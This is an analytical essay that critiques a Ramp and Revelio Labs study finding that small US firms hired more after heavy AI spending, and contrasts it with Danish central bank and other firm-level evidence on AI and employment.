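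AI might also flatten the hierarchy without making employers prefer younger workers. In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2022) studied listed US companies outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. They measured AI investment by the share of staff with AI skills. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with a 1.6% increase in the share of junior employees and declines of 0.8% in middle management and 0.7% in senior management. They suggest that better data processing makes knowledge easier to get, so employees solve more problems themselves and each manager can oversee more of them. The study covered an earlier kind of AI, used mostly for prediction, at much larger companies than those Kharazian and colleagues studied, but it found the same pattern.

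Evidence from start-ups points the other way on entry-level workers. Rembrand Koning and Hyunjin Kim found that AI-native start-ups, those built around AI, were 25% smaller than other start-ups, and that their shares of entry-level workers and of managers were both about 15% lower (Stan, 2026, *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds*). The two results could both be right, because Koning and Kim compared different companies, while the Ramp and Revelio study followed changes within companies and its filters exclude many firms that used AI from the start. Entry-level workers also made up only 37% of the combined staff of the study's heavy spenders before adoption. Still, if using AI intensively made employers prefer recent graduates, AI-native start-ups would probably show that preference too.

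I think growth at small firms more likely explains most of the change in mix, since it doesn't require employers to have changed which candidates they prefer.

### Roles and education

At high-intensity adopters, the estimated change in headcount is positive for every role:

| Role | Change in headcount | 95% confidence interval | Change in share of staff (points) | Pre-period flags for headcount |
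|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +10.3% | +4.6% to +16.3% | +0.29 | 0 of 11 |
| Administration | +7.8% | +3.4% to +12.3% | +0.40 | 1 of 11 |
| Engineering | +7.3% | +0.9% to +14.0% | −0.55 | 1 of 11 |
| Customer service | +6.3% | +1.2% to +11.6% | +0.50 | 0 of 11 |
| Marketing | +5.7% | −0.2% to +11.8% | −0.36 | 3 of 11 |
| Scientists | +5.5% | +2.1% to +9.1% | +0.28 | 0 of 11 |
| Finance | +4.6% | −0.2% to +9.6% | +0.05 | 0 of 11 |
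| Operations | +2.2% | −1.9% to +6.5% | −0.11 | 0 of 11 |

The order of the roles means little because the intervals overlap heavily and log(1 + y) shrinks the estimates most for the smallest roles. Kharazian and colleagues single out operations as the only role that did not grow. But if a typical firm had 0.3 operations workers and that number rose by 10%, the method would estimate growth of about 2%, which is what they found. The paper doesn't give the average number of operations staff, so readers can't check whether this explains the result.

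The study also finds no strong link between a role's exposure to AI and its growth. With eight roles and intervals this wide, it could easily have missed a moderate link. The estimates do make large cuts in customer service or engineering at heavy spenders unlikely, at least relative to firms that adopted later. Kharazian went further and told engineers that "AI adopters are hiring engineers faster, not slower." That holds only for headcount at heavy spenders. At low-intensity adopters, the number of engineers changed by −0.4%, with an interval from −4.8% to +4.2%.

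The make-up of staff changed more at light spenders than at heavy spenders. At light spenders, the shares of people with bachelor's degrees (+0.76 percentage points), scientists (+0.33) and MBAs (+0.21) rose, while the share in customer service fell by 0.27 points. One or two of the paper's 32 share estimates would be significant at the 5% level by chance, but eight are, including six for light spenders. This count is only a rough guide because the estimates are related, but it suggests a small, real shift towards senior and more educated staff. That is roughly what one would expect if AI were taking over some junior work, and it deserved more discussion than the paper gives it.

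The results by education at heavy spenders are weaker. The number of staff with bachelor's degrees rose 10.3% and the number with MBAs rose 5.0%, but these outcomes have four and five flagged months, respectively. Changes in the number of staff with law degrees and PhDs were too small to distinguish from zero. More graduate hiring might have raised the share of staff with bachelor's degrees, but the estimated change of +0.38 percentage points has a standard error of 0.56, and many profiles don't list a degree.

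### Sectors

Kharazian and colleagues repeated the total-headcount analysis within six groups of sectors. For high-intensity adopters they found:

| Sector group | Change in headcount | 95% confidence interval | Pre-period flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +13.4% | +1.2% to +27.1% | 0 of 11 |
| Professional and technical services | +7.1% | −2.7% to +17.9% | 3 of 11 |
| Finance and insurance | −3.0% | −17.0% to +13.5% | 0 of 11 |
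| Industry, trade, logistics and resources | −0.5% | −8.7% to +8.5% | 0 of 11 |
| Health, education and public services | +5.3% | −20.6% to +39.7% | 3 of 11 |
| Consumer, administrative, real estate and other services | −1.2% | −8.8% to +7.1% | 0 of 11 |

Only the estimate for the Information sector is statistically significant. The Ramp and Revelio Labs study attributes this to coding tools being the most mature commercial use of AI, and to software firms selling what those tools help to make. If writing and debugging code gets cheaper, a software company has more reason to expand its sales and support teams too.

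AI may have affected headcount in a sector even if the estimate there isn't significant. In finance, the standard error is 0.080 log points, so an estimated gain would have to exceed about 17% to be significant. If AI had raised headcount there by 10.2%, the estimate would be significant only about a quarter of the time. In health, education and public services, a gain of that size would produce a significant estimate about one time in ten, and the confidence interval runs from a loss of a fifth of the staff to a gain of two fifths.

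Finding a significant result in one sector and an insignificant one in another also does not prove that the two sectors differ. The estimate for information is 0.057 log points higher than the estimate for professional services, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.076.

The average gain across the five groups outside Information is about 1.0%, with an interval from −3.7% to +5.8%, when more precise estimates get more weight. An average gain of 10% across these sectors therefore looks unlikely, although professional services could still have a gain that large. The difference between this average and the estimate for Information is just short of significance at the 5% level.

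The sector estimates also look low next to the headline estimate. Information, finance and professional services together contain 63.8% of the heavy spenders. Even if all of those heavy spenders were Information firms and the rest had gained nothing, the average would be about 0.08 log points, compared with 0.097 for the full group. This may be partly because some early adopters have no later adopters in their own sector to be compared with, particularly in the late months, when the gaps are widest. The paper doesn't give the number of firms behind each sector estimate, which would help explain the shortfall. It also has no entry-level estimates by sector, so the 12.0% may come mostly from software and media companies.

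## Whether AI spending caused the hiring, and how far the result carries

Kharazian and colleagues write in their paper that AI adoption "is associated with hiring growth", which means only that the two tend to go together. Kharazian titled his announcement the same day "We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs", a claim about cause and about the whole economy. Ramp published the same announcement on its website as "Companies hire more after AI adoption", which is much closer to the evidence.

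The paper itself also slips into causal language. It refers to "gains from AI adoption" and raises the question of how governments could help more firms make the same investments, a question that only makes sense if the investments produced the growth.

Whether AI spending caused the hiring hardly matters to some readers. Kharazian advised young people choosing between two similar firms to pick the one that uses AI, because it is more likely to grow. That can be good advice even if AI has no effect, since a job seeker only needs to know which firms are likely to grow. But a business owner deciding whether to buy AI needs to know whether it would help the firm grow.

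### The authors' case

The main evidence that AI spending caused the hiring is the timing. Headcount at early and later adopters followed fairly similar paths and diverged only after the early ones bought AI. As further evidence, the study reports that headcount grew only at the firms that spent heavily.

In response to the objection that these firms were growing anyway, Kharazian told Dunham that even among firms growing at similar rates, "their growth accelerates following AI adoption". Herrera (2026), in *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up*, reported a similar reply, that many firms in the study were already growing fast but grew even faster once they had AI.

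This answers one version of the objection, because a constant lead in growth would not produce an acceleration. But the study doesn't match firms on their growth rates, and other things could also have changed around the time firms adopted AI.

The pattern across spending levels has a similar weakness, as more AI use can go with more staff because of which firms choose to use a lot of it. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that technology companies with the deepest AI use had headcounts about 36 percentage points larger than those with minimal use, and that the difference rose with each level of use. The paper links this largely to company size, because large firms can spread the fixed costs of AI over more revenue. It also found suggestive evidence that high-value firms are more likely to adopt AI, rather than that AI makes firms valuable.

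### Growth plans that lead to AI purchases

A firm that plans to expand may buy AI to prepare, so that the hiring plan causes the AI spending (reverse causation). Or a funding round may pay for both the AI and the hiring. Either would produce the order of events that the study found, with AI first and growth later. A company that has just raised money, for example, can buy AI subscriptions the same day, while its new hires take months to appear in the data.

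Big Technology cautioned that many of the growing firms were start-ups or venture-backed companies with "an imperative to grow". McElheran and her co-authors found that, even before ChatGPT, AI use among young US firms was more common in those with venture funding, recent innovation and growth-oriented strategies.

Expansion plans could even hide job losses. Suppose two firms have 30 employees each, and one raises money and buys AI. With the money alone it would have grown to 40 people, but AI lets it manage with 35. The other firm, which buys AI later, stays at 30. In the study, the adopter would appear 16.7% larger than the other firm, although AI had made it 12.5% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

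Paul Roetzer, who runs SmarterX, raised a similar point in its *True or False*. He said fast-growing firms have always hired, and the question is whether they now hire as many people as they would have three years ago. A company that once would have added 300 people might now add 30. He called the research "basically meaningless" without an answer to that question.

The study tries to test whether AI spending caused the hiring by comparing early adopters with later ones. This comparison fails if the early adopters had funding or plans that the later ones didn't have yet. The study also has no revenue data to show whether firms needed fewer people for a given amount of growth. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* describes a study of nearly 95,000 US start-ups in which generative AI apparently let firms raise money and reach milestones with fewer workers.

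If a funding round leaves a firm with 50% more staff than it would otherwise have had, averaged over the months in the study, then funding rounds could explain the whole 10.2% only if the share of firms with a recent round were 24 percentage points higher among adopters than among the comparison firms. In log points, the 10.2% is 0.097 and the 50% is 0.405, and 0.097 / 0.405 = 0.24. If 5% of comparison firms had a round in those months, about 29% of adopters would have to have had one.

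That is a lot, because only 34% of all adopters have venture backing of any age. The share is probably higher among heavy spenders, but most backed firms would still have had to start buying AI around the time of a funding round. Funding alone probably doesn't explain the full 10.2%, though it could easily explain a third or a half. A big contract, a new product or a new chief executive could have the same effect, and those don't appear in funding records.

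Research on earlier technologies gives another reason for caution. *Advanced Technology Adoption* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) combined a Census Bureau survey of technology use with employment records going back to 1978. Workplaces of firms that used robots grew 0.8% a year faster than others between 1978 and 1998, but only 0.4% a year faster from 1999 to 2018, as robots spread. Workplaces of AI-using firms were also larger and faster-growing decades before those firms could have bought the technology. A researcher who looked only at recent years might have credited the technology with faster growth that began long before it.

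Acemoglu and colleagues concluded that their results "would caution against" studies that track adopters' employment before and after adoption, which is broadly what Kharazian and colleagues do. However, Acemoglu's team compared adopters with firms that had not adopted, and did not know when each firm had bought the technology. Their warning applies fully to the 12.6% estimate, which compares adopters with firms that never adopted, and less to the 10.2% estimate, which compares them with later adopters.

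### What the pre-period flags leave open

The comparison with later adopters is also imperfect. For total headcount at high-intensity adopters, the estimates are statistically significant in 3 of the 11 months before adoption. If the months were independent, chance would produce three or more significant estimates only about 1.5% of the time. The months are related, so the true probability is higher, but the result is still evidence against the groups having been on the same path.

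Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge that the check is "less clean" for heavy spenders, but they don't print the monthly estimates or say in the text which way the groups differed. If heavy spenders were already growing faster, some of the 10.2% probably continues that trend. If their headcount had dipped just before adoption, some of the later growth may be a recovery, for example if a firm lost several people, bought AI to cope and then filled the vacancies.

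A continuation of the earlier growth trend probably can't explain the whole result. The median heavy spender grew 8.9% in the year before adoption, or about 0.7 log points a month. With the invented firm counts that reproduced the study's average earlier, the average observation comes about seven months after the baseline. Even if the comparison firms would not have grown at all, the trend would add roughly 5.2 log points, a little over half of the estimate. Average growth may have been higher than the median, but heavy spenders would have had to grow steadily about 1.3% a month faster than the comparison firms to explain the whole estimate. A lead that large would probably have caused more than three flags.

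The best evidence for the study's conclusion comes from the information sector, where heavy spenders' headcount rose 13.4% and the check flags no months. But the estimates there are much noisier, so the check could miss a difference that would be obvious in the full sample.

### Is the effect too large for the money?

Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, have a different reason for doubt. They write that such large growth from fairly low AI spending "raises questions" about whether AI investments caused it. Even at the average gain of 10.2%, payroll for the extra staff would be about 30 times what the average heavy spender initially paid for AI.

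But if AI saved each of 27 employees 5% of their time, it would free up about $170,000 worth of labour a year, far more than it cost. What matters is whether savings of that size could lead to so much hiring, and the earlier model of substitution and scale gives a rough answer. Suppose labour is the firm's only cost and it passes the whole saving on to customers. If s is the share of labour saved and ε is the elasticity of demand, staff changes by the factor

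(1 − s)^(1 − ε)

The table shows how strongly customers would have to respond to produce the study's numbers.

| Labour saved per unit | Elasticity needed for 10.2% more staff | Elasticity needed for 57.1% more staff |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 3.0 |

The middle column is believable for a small firm that can win customers from its rivals. The average effect is therefore large but not absurd, and Steele and Cruz's objection to it is weaker than it first appears. The last column, for month 24, is much harder to believe unless AI saved a lot of labour, and firms that adopted by November 2023 had weaker tools than later adopters.

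Kharazian prefers the explanation that new products add jobs, which could happen without any price cut. But few firms are left by month 24, and the comparison group waited two more years to adopt. The late months are therefore better evidence that the comparison becomes less reliable over time than that AI makes a firm 50% larger.

### Errors that could look like growth

The way the researchers built the data could cause two further problems, and they report no test for either. The examples below use invented numbers to show how large the problems might be.

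Undercounting a firm's staff just before adoption can make it look like both a heavy spender and a fast grower. If one heavy spender in ten had a recorded headcount 20% below the true one, and later records fully corrected the error, the group's average growth would appear 0.022 log points higher, nearly a quarter of the study's estimate.

The same error can affect the comparison firms. Later adopters whose headcounts are temporarily too low are also more likely to fall in the high-intensity group, so the comparison group would appear to grow more slowly than it really did in the months before those firms adopt. Both errors make early adopters look better, though probably for no more than a few months.

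The other problem is that struggling firms may drop out of the data. A firm is included only in months when it spends at least $5,000 through Ramp, and a firm in trouble is likely to cut both spending and staff. Suppose ten adopters start with 20 people each. Eight grow to 22, while two shrink to 12 and fall below the spending limit. Across all ten, headcount falls by an average of 2.6% in log terms, but the eight that remain in the data grow by 10%.

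In practice the bias would be smaller, because shrinking comparison firms drop out too. It could even be in the opposite direction, because a comparison firm must still be in business and paying through Ramp when it later adopts AI, while an early adopter can fail at any time. The net direction is hard to guess without knowing how many firms left each group.

Survival in the sample does affect employment growth in other data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from firms that were present throughout their study period. Those firms grew faster than the wider set of payroll clients and than national employment, but the main results were similar when firms could enter and leave the sample. Kharazian and colleagues could run a comparable check, since Revelio can keep counting a company's staff after the company stops using Ramp.

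### The companies' interests

Ramp and Revelio Labs both have a commercial interest in the result. Ramp, which Dunham describes as an "AI finance platform", depends on companies spending money through it, so a finding that firms grow after buying AI suits its business. Revelio sells workforce data, and a widely quoted study is good advertising for that data. Revelio's chief executive, Ben Zweig,appeared on The Chad & Cheese Podcast to discuss the company's AI Labor Market Tracker. The show's page describes intensive AI adoption as "driving" an increase, which implies causation in a way that "associated" does not.

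None of this makes the estimates wrong. The authors reported that 70% of the adopters they classified had no detectable growth, and they published the flags that weaken their main result. Stevens had also used Ramp's data to show firms replacing freelancers with AI, a finding with little promotional value.

Both datasets are private, so outsiders can't easily try other choices of sample or comparison group. Research on AI and jobs often relies on private data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, for example, use records from the payroll company ADP, which supports their lab, but they publish the occupation-level results behind their charts and offer their code on request. Ramp and Revelio could similarly publish monthly estimates and firm counts for each group of adopters without revealing any customer's data.

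### Checks that would help

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't is a promising approach, but they warn that it is hard to separate AI's effects from firms' reasons for adopting it. Several checks would narrow the possible explanations, and most need only data that Ramp and Revelio already have or could buy.

The most useful test would add the dates of funding rounds. The researchers already know which firms have venture backing, but the paper doesn't show whether they used the timing of the money. They could compare adopters only with later adopters that raised money in the same quarter, or leave out every firm that had a funding round within six months before or after adoption. If the estimate stayed near 10%, the funding explanation would be much weaker. Comparing each firm with its own earlier path, as the Danish study did, would also help,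 though it wouldn't account for a funding round that changed the path.

Ramp could also run a placebo test by checking whether firms grow after they start buying other software, such as accounting or design tools, that shouldn't have AI's effect. The researchers would use the same rule of $100 a month for three months and sort firms by spending per employee. If heavy buyers of design software also ended up 10% larger, the AI result would mostly reflect the habits of growing companies.

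Companies that adopt AI may also tend to use more of other software. Chatterji and colleagues found that listed companies with more capitalised software per employee were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, although the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant when they excluded technology and research-heavy firms. A positive placebo result would still need careful interpretation, because other software might also raise employment, and some of it now contains AI.

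Another check would ask how far the parallel-trends assumption could fail before the result disappeared. Let δ(e) be the difference in log headcount that would have existed e months after adoption without any effect of AI. The researchers could assume that this difference never changes by more, from one month to the next, than M times its largest monthly change before adoption:

|δ(e+1) − δ(e)| ≤ M × largest monthly change before adoption

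At M = 1, the groups may drift apart after adoption as fast as they did in the worst month before it. If they drifted apart by 0.5 log points in that month, drift could explain 6.5 points of the 18.8-point gap at month 12, which is 13 steps from the baseline. M would have to be about 2.9 for drift to explain the whole gap. If the worst month was 1 point, an M of about 1.4 would be enough. A full version of this calculation would also allow for sampling error. Readers would learn much more from the M at which the confidence interval first includes zero than from a count of flags.

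Payroll records would deal with missing and late profiles. Axios' *Small businesses that adopt AI hire more workers* (2026) describes a study by the payroll company Gusto, which used its own records to track headcount. Gusto found no change at AI-adopting businesses with 10 or more employees. That seems to conflict with the Ramp and Revelio result, since the heavy spenders in that study average 27 people, though Gusto identified adopters through a survey and did not sort them in the same way. More accurate headcounts also don't remove selection effects, and Gusto warned in its report that "early adopters may differ in ways we can't observe".

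To get closer to the causal effect of AI, researchers need differences in adoption that don't come from a firm's own plans. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), which covers more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues used the adoption rates of similar American firms to predict adoption by European ones. A European company's funding round can't affect how many of its American peers use AI, so it can't distort the prediction. They found 4% higher labour productivity and no adverse effect on employment. The estimate could still be biased, because strong demand in an industry could raise both AI use in America and hiring in Europe.

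An experiment would be better still. Ramp could offer a random half of willing customers a discount on AI tools and compare the two halves' headcounts a year later, much as Chandar suggested for an AI company. The discount would have to change many firms' spending for the experiment to detect a 10% difference.

### How far the result carries

Even if AI caused all of the measured growth, the 10.2% would be its average effect on firms that chose to spend heavily on it. Those firms presumably expected to benefit more than others, so a builder who bought the same tools because of a government subsidy might gain much less.

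The result also applies mostly to white-collar work at small companies, because the sample covers only active Ramp customers and nearly two thirds of the heavy spenders are in information, finance or professional services. It is weak evidence about hospitals or factories, and Kharazian and colleagues expect AI to spread more slowly where firms have to redesign how work gets done.

The study is also weak evidence about very large employers. Kharazian told Herrera that big technology companies had "definitely overhired during the pandemic" and that some now blamed AI for the resulting cuts, while AI users that hadn't overhired kept growing. He may be right, but the study doesn't measure overhiring, and its heavy spenders are a different kind of company from the ones he described. Roetzer pointed out that one company with 50,000 employees could eliminate 10,000 jobs by cutting a fifth of its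 staff. That is more than twice the roughly 4,500 jobs that the estimated gain represents across all 1,664 heavy spenders.

Adopters may also grow partly at their rivals' expense, as the French robot buyers did. In a post on X about the study, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote that adopters "may grow by gaining market share from non-adopters" while exposed occupations shrink across the economy. Kharazian told Herrera that the data show no broad job loss outside the heavy spenders, but that doesn't address this possibility, because it leaves out the adopters' competitors.

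The age of the data also limits how far the result carries. The data end in February 2026, and the last month with any comparison firms is November 2025. By the week the study appeared, Big Technology was discussing newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos. Coding agents and other tools that can complete long tasks alone have improved a great deal since most firms in the study adopted AI.

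Stronger AI tools could make the effect on staffing larger in either direction. In the model above, with an elasticity of 2, raising the labour saved from 10% to 40% increases the growth in staff from 11% to 67%. With an elasticity of 0.5, it increases the cut in staff from 5% to 23%. Real elasticity would not stay constant over such a range, and an agent that could do nearly all of a firm's tasks would leave little for extra staff to do, however much customers bought.

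Kharazian and colleagues plan to add later adopters and to follow firms beyond 24 months. Longer follow-up will be difficult with their current design because it needs heavy spenders that still haven't adopted AI, and such firms will become fewer and more unusual each year.

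## Other records of firms that adopted AI

On 16 September 2026, eleven weeks after the Ramp and Revelio study appeared, Bonin and fellow economists at Denmark's central bank reported nearly the opposite for small firms. They followed Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at firms with fewer than 100 full-time equivalents (a measure that counts two half-time jobs as one) had fallen about 15% below its earlier path, while employment at larger adopters was still on its earlier path.

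### The Danish study

The researchers could date adoption because Statistics Denmark kept asking firms about AI in 2022. Every EU country surveys its firms about their use of information technology, but the EU's statistics office dropped the AI questions that year. The researchers could therefore tell Danish firms that started using AI in 2023 from those that already used it. The missing year makes this impossible elsewhere in Europe. The staff numbers come from a monthly register of every wage payment in Denmark.

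Bonin and colleagues chose the 2023 adopters because staffing changes slowly and earlier adopters have had more time to show an effect. They also think that by 2025 so many firms used AI that the remaining non-users were no longer a credible comparison. In the survey, use rose from 15% of firms in 2023 to 43% in 2025, mostly because of tools that generate text and code. Nationalbanken's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) reports 59% by September 2025. About half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable, so they don't seem to have been boasting in the survey.

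The Danish team fitted a trend to each firm's employment in 2021 and 2022 and extended it forward. They then compared adopters' departures from this trend with those of non-users in the same industry and month.

Suppose an adopter with 50 staff had been growing 5% a year. It would have 57.9 people three years later at that rate, but it has 53, which is 0.088 log points below its trend. If non-users in its industry are 0.020 log points below their own trend, the gap between the adopter and the non-users is 0.068 log points, or 6.6%. The adopter has still added three people, so a firm below its trend has not necessarily shrunk. Employment grew in both groups in an earlier version of the study.

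| Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 | Employment relative to earlier trend |
|---|---|
| All adopters, after two years | −6% |
| All adopters, late 2025 | −11% |
| Under 100 full-time equivalents, late 2025 | −15% |
| Larger adopters, late 2025 | No detectable change |
| Occupations highly exposed to AI | −25% |
| Other occupations | −7% |
| Staff who joined within the past two years | −24% |

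The adopters hired fewer people but didn't lose staff faster than other firms, so their workforces grew older. The fall was sharper among young, university-educated workers, whereas Kharazian and colleagues found a 12.0% rise in entry-level staff at heavy spenders. Large Danish adopters also moved away from exposed occupations, but they added enough people in other jobs to keep total employment on trend. Adoption did not change wages.

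Bonin and colleagues "do not claim to find causal effects". They write that a firm's use of AI and its hiring probably both follow from a wider strategy. Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, called the result a sign that firms were adapting but would not say that AI had begun to take Danish jobs, according to Myllerup (2026), in *Nationalbanken*. The bank found no clear effect on total employment in Denmark. In Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), Krogstrup took this to mean that people who might have joined the adopters had found work elsewhere. Industries with more exposure to AI lost employment, but the researchers attribute only about a quarter of the loss to adoption. Most of the loss came from industries where firms were shrinking whether or not they used AI.

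### How far to trust the trend

Adopters and non-users both followed their trends almost exactly before 2023, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because each firm's trend is a straight line fitted to its employment in 2021 and 2022. Deviations from that line must average zero and have no upward or downward slope over those two years. The check could therefore reveal a curve in the data, but not a difference in growth between adopters and non-users, which the method has already removed.

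The bigger risk is that adopters grew unusually fast during the recovery from the pandemic and later slowed to a normal pace. The extended trend would then overshoot, and the gap would widen steadily even if AI had no effect. The observed gap widened at a roughly steady rate. But to produce the whole 11%, adopters' growth would have had to slow by about four percentage points a year more than that of non-users in the same industry, or about five and a half for the small firms. Such a slowdown would be large for a group average, so a return to normal growth probably explains only part of the result.

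The much larger fall in exposed occupations also suggests that AI was a cause, because a general slowdown at adopting firms would be more likely to affect all jobs alike. However, some exposed jobs, such as software development, had an unusual hiring boom in 2021 and 2022.

In the earlier version of *Prompting Change*, presented at the Bank of England in June, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) put the fall at about 8% over two years. Their estimate rose to about 14% when they reweighted the non-users to resemble adopters in size, wage bill, hours and pay. They found a fall under each of their weighting schemes.

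Monthly data also made the estimates more precise. When the team repeated the analysis with the same firms' annual accounts, which most studies of adoption use, the confidence bands ran from about −8% to +5%. A study with only annual accounts could easily miss a change as large as the one the team found after two years.

### Comparing the two designs

| | Ramp and Revelio Labs | Danmarks Nationalbank |
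|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Denmark |
| Adoption | At least $100 a month paid to AI vendors for three months | Firm reports using AI in an official survey |
| Amount of AI use | Two groups by AI spend per employee | Not separated |
| Staff numbers | Online profiles, weighted | Wage payments, as full-time equivalents |
| Comparison group | Later adopters in the same intensity group | Firms that report no AI use |
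| Earlier growth | Checked for differences, not removed | Each firm's 2021–22 trend removed |
| Industry adjustment | Broad sector | Detailed industry |
| Adopters | Late 2022 to late 2025 | First use in 2023 |
| Period | January 2021 to February 2026 | 2021 to late 2025 |
| Result for small firms | +10.2% at heavy spenders, average size 27 | −15% at firms with under 100 full-time equivalents |

The choice of comparison group probably doesn't explain the opposite signs. When Kharazian and colleagues compared heavy spenders with firms that never adopted AI, which is closer to the Danish approach, their estimate rose to 12.6%. The dates don't explain them either. The American study's estimates for its late months are based on firms that adopted by 2023, as the Danish firms did, and those estimates show the largest gains.

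Errors in the online profiles would have to be very large to hide a substantial fall in headcount. For a true fall of 15% to appear as a rise of 10.2%, the profiles would have to overstate adopters' headcount by about 29% relative to the comparison firms. New hires also have good reason to update their profiles, so Revelio's data should show a drop in hiring.

Removing earlier trends can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Suppose an adopter grew 9% in the year before it bought AI and 6% a year afterwards, while a comparison firm grew 3% throughout. After adoption, the adopter grows three percentage points a year faster than the comparison firm, which the American method would count as growth. The Danish method would record a fall of three points a year, because the adopter's own growth slowed from 9% to 6%.

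An adjustment like the Danish one would probably shrink the American result but not reverse it, because the heavy spenders' earlier growth could account for only a little over half of the 10.2%.

Differences in how much AI firms used don't seem to explain why the Danish and American results differ. The Danish survey doesn't distinguish a firm with one chatbot subscription from one that has rebuilt its business around AI, so most Danish adopters may have been light users, and light spenders in the American study did not grow. But if 30% of small Danish adopters were heavy users and gained 10.2%, as in the American study, the other 70% would have to be about 24% below trend to produce the Danish average. The lower end of Kharazian and colleagues' interval for light spenders is −3.7%, although those firms averaged 193 people and the study gives no separate estimate for small ones.

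The kind of firm in each sample may better explain the difference between the studies. The firms in the June version of the Danish study were on average 22 years old. The American firms that spent heavily on AI were already growing fast, and most were in information, finance or professional services. A growing software company may use AI to launch another product, while an established firm may use it to avoid replacing people who leave.

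The Danish data offer some support for this. Bonin and colleagues compared the whole range of growth among small adopters and small non-users. The fastest-growing adopters grew about as much as the fastest-growing non-users, and the shortfall appeared at the median and below. If the American heavy spenders resemble the fastest-growing Danish adopters, the Danish result would imply no change for them instead of a 15% shortfall. It still wouldn't account for a 10.2% gain, though funding rounds or expansion plans could explain some of that gain.

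What firms use AI for could also reverse the relationship between adoption and employment. Ramp's definition of AI spending includes tokens that a company buys to run products it sells, and those purchases rise with sales. A Danish firm's use of a chatbot to draft letters has no such link to revenue. In *From the firm- to the application-level*, Castellacci (2026) reviewed 44 recent firm-level studies, found that only four recorded the objective of AI use, and argued that firm-level measures average over very different applications.

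These two studies can't show the effect of the country itself, because everything else differs between them too. They also can't show the effect of asking firms about AI instead of tracking their payments for it, because neither team had both measures for the same firms.

### Other studies that reach into the chatbot years

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), another Danish study, complicates the central bank's result. Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to monthly administrative records. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, either for workers who used chatbots or at workplaces that adopted them, and could rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. The work itself did change, with new tasks such as checking AI output.

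The results may conflict partly because the data cover different people. An employer can stop hiring without changing its existing staff's hours or pay, so estimates for individual workers would miss the change. The workplace estimates are harder to reconcile with a 6% shortfall after two years. Timing may explain some of the difference, since the records in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* end in December 2024 and nearly half of the central bank's 11% gap opened after that. The two studies also sampled differently, one starting from workers in a few exposed occupations and the other from firms across the economy.

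Evidence on large companies comes from earnings calls, the quarterly meetings in which managers of listed firms answer investors' questions. In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) used a language model to search 340,361 transcripts for statements that a company was using or investing in AI. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had made such statements in two consecutive quarters. They then paired 1,296 adopters with firms that never adopted AI but were similar in size, profitability, debt and earlier growth.

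After adoption, employment grew about one percentage point a year more slowly at the adopters than at the matched firms. Rice and Guerrini estimate a statistically insignificant slowdown of 0.3 points before ChatGPT's release and a significant one of 0.7 points after it, and they conclude that the pattern changed when generative AI arrived. The employment estimates are too imprecise to establish that change, because they differ by 0.35 points and the standard error of the difference is about 0.5 if they are independent. The evidence for a change in revenue per employee is stronger. Relative to the matched firms, it fell 1.4% a year before the release and rose 1.6% a year after it.

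The effect on employment, 1.9 points a year, was clearest at firms in the middle third by assets. Those are mid-sized listed companies, so the result is weak evidence about firms of 27 people. Managers may also talk about AI to explain a restructuring they had already planned, a problem Rice and Guerrini acknowledge.

Other European work has found no job losses. Aldasoro and colleagues found a 4% rise in productivity, which they attribute to more capital per worker. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe ECB study finds* (2026), researchers who compared hiring at about 5,000 firms in a 2025 European Central Bank survey concluded that AI was not yet replacing workers. None of these studies found growth close to that of Ramp's heavy spenders.

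### Firms that replaced freelancers

The clearest sign in Ramp's own data of AI replacing workers concerns freelancers, who were never on the payroll. Stevens tracked spending from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025 at firms that had bought work on marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT's release. He counted only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic as AI spending, because he couldn't reliably separate AI purchases from other payments to Google, Meta or Microsoft.

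Stevens sorted firms by the share of their spending that went to freelancers in the second quarter of 2022, reasoning that firms that relied heavily on freelancers had more to gain from trying AI. He then used difference-in-differences to compare firms at different levels of reliance before and after the release.

At the firms that relied most on freelancers, which had spent at least 75% on them, the freelance share of spending fell by 15 percentage points relative to the firms that relied on them least. The AI share rose by 0.8 points. Stevens divides the rise by the fall and estimates that three cents of AI spending replaced each dollar of freelance spending. (The rounded figures give about five cents, and his estimate comes from 500 random resamples of the data.) For firms that had spent 50% to 75% on freelancers, the figure was 30 cents. Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between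 the two.

Three cents is therefore the low end of a tenfold range, and it comes from very unusual companies. In late 2021, freelance marketplaces made up 0.66% of total spending in Stevens's data. A firm where they made up 75% or more may have been using Ramp for little else. Suppose it spent $10,000 on Ramp, $8,000 of it on freelancers, and later moved its rent and software bills there, bringing the total to $40,000. The freelance share would fall from 80% to 20% without any cut in freelance work. Stevens also notes that the most reliant firms had been spending significantly more on freelancers in late 2021, so their share may have been falling before ChatGPT.

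Some replacement still seems likely. Total spending on the marketplaces was shrinking by the third quarter of 2024, and more than half of the businesses that had used them in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. The three-cent figure also leaves out part of the cost of replacing freelancers, because Stevens could not see what firms spent on computing to run AI themselves or on hiring engineers to build and maintain it.

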